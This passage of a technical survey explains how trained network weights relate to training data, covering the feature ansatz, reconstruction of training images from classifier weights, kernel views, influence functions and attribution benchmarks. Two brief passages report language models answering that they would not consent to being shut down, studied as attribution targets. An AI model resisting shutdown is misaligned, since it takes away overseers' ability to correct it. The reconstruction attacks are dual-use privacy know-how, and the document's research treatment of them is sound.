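The matrices can show when a network relies on the wrong features. One network detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but both matrices had their largest diagonal entries around the eyes. When the researchers replaced the lips in all test images with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66%. When they replaced the eyes, it fell by 27.22%, to a level not far above chance. This analysis requires only the trained network, not a theory of where its weights came from.

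Proofs exist for special cases, including networks trained on a single example from zero weights. In a deep linear network with one weight per layer and all L weights equal to a, the slope of the output is aᴸ, so G = a²ᴸ and the first layer's squared weight is a² = G^(1/L). Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove this relation for deep linear networks with full weight matrices under gradient flow, provided that neighboring layers start out balanced. In the two-weight network from earlier, balanced means a² = b². Weight decay makes any initial imbalance shrink exponentially, so with weight decay the relation eventually holds from any starting weights.

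The exponent therefore depends on depth, and the square root is correct only for two layers. For nonlinear networks, Simon and colleagues call the ansatz "heuristic and inexact", although it often predicts the leading eigenvectors of WᵀW very well.

### Recursive feature machines

G can be computed for any function with slopes, not just a network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this to build the recursive feature machine, which learns features without training a network. It measures the similarity of two examples as

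K(x, z) = exp(−γ√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))),

where γ is a setting and M determines how much each direction counts toward the distance. M starts as the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally. The machine then repeats three steps:

1. Fit the labels with the dual form of ridge regression, using the similarities K in place of dot products.
2. Compute G for the fitted function.
3. Use G as the new M.

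Directions that affect the predictions count for more in the next round, and irrelevant ones count for less. In one test, the task was to tell trucks from airplanes in photographs where the color of a small star in the corner indicated the correct label. The first fit reached 55.8% accuracy on new images. After more rounds, M was concentrated on the star, and accuracy reached 100%.

Each round uses only the data and the previous M, so the procedure doesn't need a trained network. It still finds features similar to those a trained network learns. On 12 face-classification tasks, the leading eigenvector of M had a correlation above 0.99 with the leading eigenvector of WᵀW in the first layer of a trained network. This comes close to calculating part of a trained network from data, but it covers only the first layer, and many different weight matrices have the same WᵀW.

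On the 121 tabular tasks, recursive feature machines averaged 85.37% accuracy. The best of 179 older methods, a random forest, averaged 81.96%, and neural networks averaged 79.37%. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) used recursive feature machines to find directions that represent concepts inside AI models.

### The Features at Convergence Theorem

The ansatz is a pattern without a general derivation. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace it with an exact relation that follows from the zero-slope condition in one step. Multiply both sides of the sum for W by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀδᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, written ∇ₕℓᵢ, so

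WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ (∇ₕℓᵢ)hᵢᵀ.

The theorem requires weight decay and a zero gradient with respect to W. It applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, whatever the rest of the network looks like. Unlike the ansatz, it has no exponent to adjust. On deep linear networks of several depths, the two sides of the theorem's equation had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999, where 1 means they are proportional.

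The multiplication loses some information. If W is zero, for example, the theorem holds even where the slopes are not zero and training would continue. The original sum for W is the stronger statement, but the theorem can be compared directly with the ansatz.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained five-layer ReLU networks on MNIST and on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, with squared loss and a weight decay of 0.0001. At the end of training, the theorem's right-hand side generally had a higher correlation with WᵀW than G did. The theorem always holds at a stationary point, so the experiment tests only whether ordinary training comes close enough to one for the theorem to be useful, and for these networks it did.

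They also replaced G with the theorem's matrix in the recursive feature machine. The table shows average accuracy on 120 tabular data sets from the public UCI repository.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Feature learning with the theorem | 85.22% |
| Feature learning with the ansatz | 85.10% |
| No feature learning | 83.71% |

Learning features adds about 1.5 percentage points, but the two ways of learning them differ too little to favor either. A variant of the theorem's update that averages each new M with the previous one scored 84.99%.

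The two methods agree closely because, for a common type of similarity function, they add up the same matrices, one for each pair of training examples, and differ only in how much weight they give each pair. Both give more weight to similar pairs. On a modular addition task, the two sets of weights were almost exactly proportional.

### Where the ansatz fails

Tansley and colleagues give a simple counterexample. The correct function is max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), and the inputs are spread evenly over the four quadrants of the plane. A network with two ReLU neurons can compute this function exactly with first-layer weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so WᵀW is the identity matrix. Each neuron is on for half the inputs, and both are on together for a quarter, so G has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5). Every positive power of G has nonzero off-diagonal entries, so none is proportional to WᵀW.

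Weight decay rules out repairing the match by adding a third neuron with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero, even though this neuron would not change the function. Its output has no effect, so its error signal is zero and its input weights must also be zero at convergence.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a case in which G and WᵀW are almost unrelated. The correct output is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Nearly all the training inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0), and about one in 100,000 is drawn at random from a larger set. At (1, 1, 0, 0), the output changes only with x₁ and x₂, so they dominate the average in G. But the network can produce the small term 0.02x₁x₂ with small weights, while x₃x₄ needs large ones, so x₃ and x₄ dominate WᵀW.

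They trained a network with ten hidden neurons, each of which squares its weighted sum, for a million steps on this problem. The cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for the theorem's matrix and below 0.068 for G. They also prove that for any exponent, suitable data can bring the ansatz's similarity arbitrarily close to zero. Such lopsided data may be rare in practice, but the example shows that the ansatz doesn't account for inputs that matter often and still need little weight.

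### Classifiers trained without weight decay

Without weight decay, λ is zero and the sum for W would divide by zero. A classifier trained with the logistic loss also has no stationary point to reach once it labels every example correctly. This loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)), where y is the label (+1 or −1) and f is the network's output. Larger weights make every correct answer more confident and the loss smaller, so the weights keep growing, though their direction can still converge.

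The hardest examples determine that direction. When the loss is small, each example's pull on the weights is roughly proportional to e^(−yf). If yf is 10 for one example and 12 for another, the first pulls about 7 times as strongly. Once the weights have grown enough to double both outputs, the ratio is about 55. In the limit, only the examples with the smallest yf matter, and these are said to lie on the margin.

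Lyu and Li in 2019, and Ji and Telgarsky in 2020, proved a precise version for gradient flow. The network must be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. This holds for plain ReLU networks with no biases after the first layer. Once the training loss is low enough, the direction of the weights tends to a solution of

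θ = Σ μᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ), with μᵢ ≥ 0.

Here θ is the list of all the weights, scaled so that yf = 1 on the margin, and ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output with respect to θ. The coefficient μᵢ is zero for every example not on the margin.

For a single neuron without an activation function, ∇f(xᵢ) is just xᵢ, and the equation describes a support vector machine. If the points (1, 0) and (3, −1) have label +1 and the point (0, 1) has label −1, the solution is θ = (1, −1), the first point minus the third. The point (3, −1) has yf = 4, so it is not on the margin and contributes nothing to θ. In a deeper network the gradients depend on θ, so the equation is again a self-consistency condition. A network that satisfies it is at a stationary point of the margin problem but does not necessarily have the widest margin.

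### Recovering training images from the weights

Researchers can also use the margin equation in reverse, to recover the data from the weights. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, took a finished classifier's weights as known and treated the training images as the unknowns. They started from random images xᵢ and coefficients μᵢ, and adjusted both by gradient descent to minimize

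‖θ − Σ μᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

with extra penalties for negative coefficients and for pixel values outside the valid range. They did not need to know the number of training images, only an upper limit on it.

The networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons and were trained on 500 images, either odd and even digits from MNIST or animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. The method recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but easy to recognize. No more than three or four of the 1,000 first-layer neurons had weights that resembled a training image, so the images are spread over all the weights rather than stored in individual neurons.

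The conditions favored reconstruction. The networks trained for a million passes through the data, with every image in every step, and reached a loss below 0.000001. The first layer started from very small weights, which improved the results considerably. There were also more equations than unknowns. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.1 million weights, each of which gives one equation, and the unknowns are the roughly 1.5 million numbers in 500 color images of 32 by 32 pixels. As the theory predicts, the images reconstructed well were on the margin, and larger training sets made reconstruction harder.

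Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times and picked out the best results by comparing them with the real training images. Someone without those images would have to guess which results were genuine.

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes, to other losses and to networks trained with weight decay. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) examined how success depends on the number of weights. It used squared loss to train two-layer networks and residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output. In one CIFAR-10 demonstration, the last layer alone had four times as many weights as the training set had pixel values.

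### When the weights do not determine the data

Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a single solution. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for two-layer networks with different activation functions. In a linear network, the margin equations contain the data only through the sum Σ μᵢyᵢxᵢ. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1), with equal labels and coefficients of 1, therefore give the same equations as the single point (1, 1) with the same label and coefficient. If the neurons square their weighted sums, the equations determine only the matrix Σ μᵢyᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ.

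With cubes or higher powers, they prove that the equations almost always determine every example on the margin if the inputs are linearly independent vectors of length 1 and the network has enough neurons. For cubes and inputs with d coordinates, the theorem requires at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons. That is 307,720 neurons for images of 28 by 28 pixels, far more than the 1,000 per layer that Haim and colleagues used, so the theorem does not explain their success.

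ReLU networks share the weakness of linear ones as long as no neuron switches on or off. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Prior, No Leakage* that one can then split a training point in two and still satisfy the equation. For example, one can replace (2, 1), which has a coefficient of 1, with (3, 1) and (1, 1), which have coefficients of ½ each, if all three points have the same label and turn on the same neurons. One can also merge two such points into one between them. If the training data do not span all input directions, a two-layer network has false training sets arbitrarily far from the real one, because the weights contain no information about the missing directions.

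An attacker therefore needs to know something about the data beforehand, such as the range of pixel values. Refael and colleagues tested this by adding a constant to every pixel before training, then running the search without knowing the shift. With a shift of 0.5 the reconstructions were vague, and with a shift of 5 they failed completely.

Haim and colleagues recovered better images from networks that had trained longer, whereas Refael and colleagues conclude that such networks are harder to attack. Both can be right, because longer training makes the real images fit the equation better but also lets false images farther from the real ones fit it. Haim and colleagues knew the pixel range, which excludes many of the false images.

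The margin problem also depends on the training method. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, rescales the step for each weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon* finds that, under idealized conditions, the margin problem for Adam minimizes the largest weight instead of the sum of the squared weights.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) gives the conditions for this problem and for the corresponding one for Muon, a newer method that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole.

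Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, adapted the reconstruction method to both. For ordinary gradient descent, the equation uses the exact direction of the whole list of weights. For Adam, it uses much less information, only the positions and signs of the largest weights. In their main experiments, with 500 training images, networks trained with Muon gave the clearest reconstructions, and those trained with Adam gave mostly unrecognizable ones. Whether Muon gave clearer reconstructions than ordinary gradient descent, and by how much, depended on the architecture and the amount of data. Reconstructions from networks trained with Adam were consistently poor, but better attacks might still succeed.

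According to *ImpMIA* (2025), reconstruction of this kind has worked only with training sets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly with simple networks. *ImpMIA* uses the margin equation for the easier task of deciding which examples from a given pool were in the training set.

### How close do large language models come?

All these relations require training to have converged, or nearly so. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Boix-Adsera and colleagues, the correlation between the theorem's matrix and WᵀW was low for most of training, then rose sharply to almost 1 near the end, when the networks fitted their training data. The theorem therefore describes the features of a trained network but not how they develop during training.

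Large language models are further from meeting these conditions. Developers usually stop training while the loss is still falling, often after about one pass through most of the text. They also commonly use AdamW, which rescales the gradient of the loss but applies weight decay separately. Even a model trained to convergence this way would generally not satisfy the theorem in its original form, because λW would balance the rescaled gradient rather than the gradient itself.

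Tansley and colleagues report that Radhakrishnan and colleagues, in a 2024 version of their work, found that the ansatz also holds in transformers. But Boix-Adsera and colleagues did not test their theorem on a language model, so how closely a large one satisfies it remains an open question. Anyone with a model's weights and training text could measure this by averaging δᵢhᵢᵀ over a large sample of the text and comparing the result with −λW in each layer.

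## Can a trained network be divided into contributions from single training examples?

Another expression for the weights adds up every change made during training, so it is exact at any stage, not only at convergence.

### Adding up the training steps

Suppose that gradient descent processes one example at a time, without weight decay. At step t, let hₜ be a layer's input and δₜ its error signal, as in the previous section. The step subtracts ηδₜhₜᵀ from the layer's weights, where η is the step size. After T steps,

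W = W₀ − η Σ δₜhₜᵀ,

where W₀ contains the starting weights. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, call this the dual form of a layer and trace it to work on single neurons from the 1960s. With weight decay, each step also shrinks the existing weights slightly, so the older terms fade. If the error signals eventually stop changing, the faded terms add up to the convergence equation from the previous section.

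Each error signal depends on the network at that step, which makes the order of the examples matter. Take a single neuron with no activation function, zero starting weights and a step size of 0.1, and train it on the two points from the ridge regression example, first (1, 0) with label 1 and then (1, 1) with label 2. After one pass,

w = 0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.36 × (1, 1).

In the opposite order, the coefficients are 0.12 and 0.4. The point (1, 0) contributes less when it comes second, because the step on (1, 1) has already reduced its error. The dual form is therefore not an explicit formula. In a deep network, the only general way to find the error signals is to run the training. The dual form also requires plain gradient descent or a close variant. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so its steps are not products of an error signal and an input.

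The dual form does show how a layer uses its training data. For a new input h, the layer's output is

Wh = W₀h − η Σ (hₜ·h)δₜ.

The dot product hₜ·h acts as a score for how strongly the new input retrieves a past one. Irie and colleagues recorded every layer input while they trained a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits. Training took 3,000 steps with 128 images each, so each layer's sum had 384,000 terms. They added up the scores for each digit. Among images the network classified correctly, the correct digit had the highest total 75% of the time in the first layer and 85% in the last. The highest individual scores were less reliable. For one image of a 6, some zeros scored at least as high as the best-matching sixes.

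In another experiment, a network was trained on digits and then on pictures of clothing. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%, although every term from the digits was still in the sum. For example, one handwritten 1 had high scores with pictures of dresses, which shared a label with the digit 3, and the network classified it as a 3.

These experiments were small because the dual form takes up so much space. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights. In a language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) adds a term to the layer's dual form, which would contain about 8 × 10¹⁵ numbers after training on a trillion tokens.

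### Linearized networks

The terms of the dual form would be predictable if the network's gradients stayed fixed during training. Let θ be the list of all the weights, θ₀ their starting values, and g(x) the gradient of the output for input x at the start. For small changes in the weights,

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is called the linearized network. It is linear in the weights but not in x, so training it with squared loss is linear regression with g(x) in place of x.

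Let J be the matrix with one training example's gradient in each row. Every training step moves the weights by a combination of these rows, so θ − θ₀ = Jᵀa for some list of coefficients a. If y contains the labels and f₀ the starting outputs, an exact fit requires JJᵀa = y − f₀. Solving for a gives

θ − θ₀ = JᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀), with K = JJᵀ.

K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. Each entry is the dot product of two examples' gradients and measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for the other. The formula is the dual form of ridge regression without weight decay, with gradients in place of inputs. It is explicit if K is invertible, works for any architecture with gradients, and gives each example one coefficient.

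The two-weight network from earlier, with output ab, shows when the approximation is good. Suppose training must raise the output by 1. If both weights start at 10, the formula increases each by 0.05, and the true increase is 0.0499. If both start at 0.1, the formula increases each by 5, which would give an output of 26 instead of 1.01. The true increase is 0.905. The gradient grows by half a percent during training in the first case and tenfold in the second.

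Extreme width has the same effect as large starting weights. For example, a network might have n pairs of weights, with each weight starting at +1 or −1 at random, and output the sum of the pairs' products divided by √n. Because small changes across the pairs add up, each weight has to move by only 1/(2√n) to raise the output by 1, which is 0.005 for 10,000 pairs. Each neuron therefore responds to its inputs almost exactly as before.

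Researchers call this lazy training, in contrast to feature learning, where the neurons' responses change substantially. A lazy network cannot learn new features because K, which determines which examples the network treats as similar, is fixed before training uses any labels. The recursive feature machine in the previous section had the same limitation in its first round, before it updated its measure of similarity.

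Training an ordinary network can be far from lazy. In the face-classification networks of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the first-layer weights came to favor particular parts of the face, whereas lazy training would have left them close to their random starting values. In word2vec, the embeddings start near zero and grow during training, and the linearized formula is least accurate in this case. Briefly fine-tuning an already trained model may be closer to lazy training because the weights move less.

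### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input x with stored examples:

y = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b.

In a kernel machine, the function K (the kernel) measures similarity, and each example has a fixed coefficient aᵢ. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains that people consider these models interpretable because the stored examples closest to an input are responsible for the answer. The linearized network is a kernel machine, apart from its starting output. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) argues that the same is true of every network trained by gradient descent, whether or not the training is lazy.

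His proof starts from gradient flow, under which the output for x changes at the rate

dy/dt = −Σ ℓ′ᵢKₜ(x, xᵢ).

Here ℓ′ᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for example i, and Kₜ is the tangent kernel computed from the weights at time t. Adding these changes over all of training to the starting output gives the final output. Domingos defines the path kernel as the integral of Kₜ over training, and aᵢ as the average of −ℓ′ᵢ, weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ). The final output then has the form of a kernel machine, with the starting output as b.

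The difficulty is that aᵢ now depends on x. Suppose −ℓ′ᵢ for some training example is 1 during the first half of training and 0.2 during the second. One new input resembles the example only in the first half, and another resembles it equally strongly but only in the second. Both inputs have the same path kernel value with the example, but the example's coefficient is 1 for the first input and 0.2 for the second. An ordinary kernel machine would use one coefficient for both. Domingos acknowledges this dependence in a remark after the proof, but argues that the coefficients still play a similar role. He also gives a version that moves ℓ′ᵢ into the kernel, so that every coefficient is −1. The resulting kernel is not symmetric in its two inputs, though a standard kernel must be.

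The dependence on x disappears if Kₜ stays constant, because the weighted average is then the same for every x. The theorem therefore gives an ordinary kernel machine for lazy networks, but not in general for networks that learn features.

Later work made the result exact for real training steps. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) treats each step separately and follows the weights along the straight line from their old values to their new ones. Within a step, the loss slopes are fixed and don't depend on the new input. This removes the objection, but the result is a sum of kernel machines, one for each step. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) extends Domingos's original theorem to learning rates that vary over time, which only adds a factor inside the integral.

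Domingos draws two broader conclusions that do not follow from the theorem. He says it makes deep networks much easier to interpret and casts doubt on the idea that they discover new representations of the data. But the path kernel is built from the network's own gradients throughout training, so it already reflects any features the network learns. For the same reason, two examples can be close under the path kernel without looking alike to a person, and explaining why they are close requires explaining the network.

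### What influence functions estimate

The dual form and the path kernel record how each example changed the network during training. An auditor may instead want to know how the network would have turned out without a given example. The two can differ because the remaining examples partly make up for the missing one. In the ridge regression case, deleting one point more than doubled the other point's coefficient.

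Influence functions estimate the effect of a deletion without retraining. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. At the optimum, all slopes of the training objective are zero. Removing example z, whose loss is ℓ(z), leaves slopes of −∇ℓ(z). If the weights change by Δθ, the slopes change by about HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the objective's second derivatives. The slopes return to zero when

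Δθ = H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

The effect on any quantity f, such as the loss on a test question, is then about ∇f·H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

For the ridge weights (0.8, 0.6), the estimated change from deleting the point (1, 1) is (−0.12, −0.24). The true change is (−0.3, −0.6), in the same direction but 2.5 times as large. The estimate is far off because the deletion removes half the data. If each point appeared 1,000 times and one copy of (1, 1) were deleted, the error would be about 0.1%.

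In a neural network, the Hessian H may have no inverse, and training usually stops before the slopes are zero. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces H with G + cI, where G approximates H by treating the network's outputs as linear in the weights, and c is a small constant. This is the linearized network again, but expanded around the weights at the end of training instead of the start.

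The replacement also changes what the formula estimates, which is now the effect of adjusting the finished network to do better or worse on one example while keeping its weights and its outputs on the training data close to what they were. Retraining from the beginning could give a different result. For example, if an example helped a circuit to form early on, a small adjustment at the end would not reveal it. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they checked their estimates against the adjusted network, not retrained models.

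### The Anthropic study and its successors

Their study, by Anthropic and academic researchers, covered language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work with influence functions had 300 million. The main obstacle was inverting G. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the relevant block of G has about 17 million rows. A method called EK-FAC treats a layer's inputs and error signals as independent, so it works with only two matrices of about 4,096 rows each.

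In one case, an AI assistant had refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training passages shared short strings of words with the answer, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. The influential passages for larger models were consistently related to the answers in more abstract ways. The influence was also spread over many passages, which is evidence that typical answers do not come from memorizing a handful of texts.

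Surprisingly, a passage had significant influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. The study searched only part of the training text, included only some of each model's layers, and did not cover fine-tuning.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) scored all 365 million passages of a training set for their influence on a model with 8 billion parameters. But Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attributed this to errors in the approximate inverse Hessian, to incomplete convergence and, more basically, to the fact that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behavior. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), however, showed in *Better Training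 Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that a more accurate inverse can give significantly better attributions.

### How well do the scores predict retraining?

The standard test is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and record a result for each, such as the loss on a test question. They add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the results. A score of 1 means the sums put the subsets in the same order as the results do.

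Randomness in training lowers the score, because two runs on the same subset can give different results. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, found that for a small image classifier, the variance from randomness was typically 3.43 times the variance from the choice of subset. By their formula, even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the ratio was 0.39, so a perfect method would score about 0.85 with one retraining. Randomness alone therefore does not easily explain low scores for language models.

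*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the problem by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so that only the choice of examples can change the result. It computes the exact derivative of a test loss with respect to the weight given to each training example, by working backward through all the training steps. It scored 0.96 for an image classifier trained without a random 1% of its data, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it scored 0.97.

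Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the measurement and obtained 0.91 for the same kind of image classifier and 0.995 for fine-tuning a 92-million-parameter language model. The classifier's score fell to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the images. The derivative describes only small changes to the data, so its predictions get worse as more examples are removed.

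This accuracy requires three to five training runs for each question, or at least 1,500 runs for 500 questions. Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by following combinations of questions backward through training. Their method, SPELL, scored 0.55 on the language model and 0.45 on the image classifier with 100 backward passes for 500 questions.

Most methods for larger models don't compute the exact derivative. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses and stores each example's gradient so it needn't be recomputed for each question. On GPT-2, LoRIF scored 0.34 and took about five minutes for 487 questions, whereas EK-FAC scored 0.39 and took 20 hours. LoRIF also works on the fine-tuning data of a 70-billion-parameter model, but repeated retraining to check its rankings is infeasible at that size. The researchers instead trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked examples,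 which raised the probability of the answer in question by about 0.4%.

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, is harder still. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a trained model's activations to imitate extra training on chosen subsets of the data, then uses a Lasso to divide the subsets' effects among single examples. It scored highest of the methods tested on models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, but only between 0.16 and 0.18. On the largest model, comparing texts with a general-purpose similarity model scored 0.13, slightly higher than a gradient-based method at 0.11.

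| Method | Attributed training | Cost | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Fine-tuning, 2 billion parameters | 3–5 training runs per question | 0.97 |
| SPELL | Fine-tuning, 92 million | 100 backward passes for 500 questions | 0.55 |
| EK-FAC | GPT-2, 124 million | 20 hours for 487 questions | 0.39 |
| LoRIF | GPT-2, 124 million | 5 minutes, plus 550 gigabytes of stored gradients | 0.34 |
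| STRIDE | Pretraining, 1.38 billion | 10 hours for 500 questions | 0.17 |
| LoRIF | Fine-tuning, 70 billion | 14 minutes for 1,000 questions, plus 1.4 terabytes | Not measured |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the tasks differ and the first two methods predict how one particular training run would have changed. Still, the near-perfect scores all come from small networks or from fine-tuning, and no one has shown similar accuracy for pretraining a large language model.

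Checking the scores can take far more GPU time than computing them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used 190 GPU-hours for attribution. Training its 275 models, nearly all of them for validation, took about 5,700 hours on faster GPUs.

*Learned, Then Lost* (2026) tested the effect of a single example by comparing two pretraining runs that were identical to the last bit for 199 steps and then differed in one row of one batch. Their weights ended up 44% as far apart as those of two runs with different random seeds. But along the straight line between the two networks, the loss rose only 3% as much as it did between networks with different seeds. One example can therefore change many weights without producing a very different solution, so individual weights are a poor measure of how much an example mattered.

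### What a ranked list of documents explains

Attribution can find the source of a specific behavior. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, some training examples contained factual errors, such as naming Canada instead of Italy. Removing the ten top-ranked examples for each entity and retraining made the model repeat the errors less often, and attribution methods did better at this than simpler baselines. This is an easy case because the behavior came from a few planted examples. Grosse and colleagues found that influence is usually spread much more widely.

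A training example can also rank high because of similar wording rather than because it affected the model. Dagli and colleagues put copies of benchmark problems into fine-tuning data and searched for them with AirRep, a method based on text representations. AirRep found 90% of the copies the model had memorized and 94% of those the model had not. Finding matching text this way doesn't show that the text influenced the model's answer.

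In another example, a 7-billion-parameter model generated text saying it would not let anyone shut it down, and STRIDE ranked a legal text about US government shutdowns as the most influential. The word "shutdown" may really have linked the two, or the ranking may be wrong. Nobody can tell without retraining, and STRIDE's low scores on smaller models are a reason for caution. Different methods may also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 of them on seven models, and its results suggest that they agree more when comparing the importance of two examples than when judging the relevance of examples across the whole training set.

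Even perfect scores for single documents would not capture how documents work together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which the model succeeds only if it has seen at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Groups 1 and 2 might state one fact and groups 3 and 4 another, with the answer requiring both. Removing any single group has no effect, but removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the model fail. If all four groups get the same score, the scores also cannot show that groups 1 and 3 together are enough for the model to succeed, while groups 1 and 2 are not.

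A ranked list also doesn't show how the model computes its output. If a model adds two numbers correctly, the list may contain pages of arithmetic without showing whether the model carries digits, looks up memorized sums or does something else. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) comes closer by computing influence only on the weights of one interpretable part of a model, and it checks the results by retraining models of up to 160 million parameters. Its lists connect a known mechanism to the texts that shaped it, but researchers first have to find the mechanism by other means.

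## Can a transformer's weights be computed from word statistics?

The dual form of a language model's layer has one term for every training token. If the layer's input depended only on the current word, all the terms in which "ball" follows "red" could merge into one, with a coefficient that depends on how often the pair occurs. A transformer comes close to meeting this condition early in training. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives approximate formulas for a transformer's weight matrices from word counts, but its proof covers only the first few training steps.

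### Attention and next-token prediction

A language model reads a text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its usual loss, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the training text. A model that gives 3,000 words equal probability has a loss of ln 3,000, or about 8.0.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. To predict the word after "the fish swam in the", the model uses the attention matrix A to compare the last word with every word so far and give each a score. A softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The model then transforms each word's list with the value matrix V, averages the results in proportion to the shares, and adds that average to the last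 position's list. After the final layer, the output matrix W_O converts this list into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

Most transformers also have a feed-forward network of ordinary neurons, called an MLP, in each layer, but Im and colleagues leave it out of their theory. They also represent each word by a list as long as the vocabulary, with a one in the word's own place and zeros elsewhere. Every weight matrix then has one row and one column per word, so each entry corresponds to a pair of words.

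### The first three training steps

Suppose that all the weights start at zero and that each gradient descent step uses the whole training set and a step size η.

Before the first step, the model gives all N words in the vocabulary the same probability. Each time word j follows word i, the gradient raises entry (i, j) of the output matrix, and it lowers all of row i by the 1/N that the model had predicted for each word. The first step therefore gives W_O = ηB̄, where

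B̄ᵢⱼ = P(i, j) − P(i)/N.

Here P(i, j) is the share of neighboring word pairs that consist of i followed by j, and P(i) is the frequency of i. No other matrix changes, because the others affect the predictions only through W_O, which was zero.

In the second step, the value matrix starts to change. Attention still weights all words so far equally, so each position receives their average. The value matrix is then approximately V = η²Φ̄ᵀB̄ᵀ, where Φ̄ is a context table. Its entry for words i and j is the share of the preceding text that consists of word j, summed over every occurrence of word i and divided by the total number of positions. A constant is then subtracted from each column so that the column adds up to zero. In "the fish swam in the pond", the pair table links "pond" only to the "the" right before it, while the context table also links "pond" to "fish", which makes up one fifth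 of the preceding words.

The attention matrix first moves in the third step, once the value matrix is no longer zero. After s steps,

W_O ≈ sηB̄,

V ≈ ½s(s − 1)η²Φ̄ᵀB̄ᵀ,

A ≈ c·η⁴Q̄, with c = s(s − 1)(s − 2)(3s − 1)/24.

The table Q̄ also comes from the training text, so all three formulas are explicit. Each formula keeps only the leading term of its matrix, which is the largest term when sη is small. The matrices grow unevenly because their leading terms contain different powers of η. With η = 0.005, the coefficients after five steps are 0.025 for the output matrix, 0.00025 for the value matrix and 0.00000002 for the attention matrix.

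### What the tables contain

A third table, Σ = B̄ᵀB̄, measures how interchangeable two words are, in the sense that they follow the same words. For example, if the training texts are "red ball", "red truck", "big ball" and "big truck", the rows of B̄ for "red" and "big" have 1/8 in the columns for "ball" and "truck" and −1/8 in the columns for "red" and "big". The other rows are zero. Σ is then 1/32 for the pair "ball" and "truck" but −1/32 for the pair "red" and "ball".

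Im and colleagues computed the tables from TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. In B̄, the words most strongly linked to "red" included "ball", "balloon" and "truck". In Σ, those most strongly linked to "happy" included "sad", "excited" and "scared", and in Φ̄, those most strongly linked to "fish" included "pond", "lake" and "water". These are selected examples from each word's top 30.

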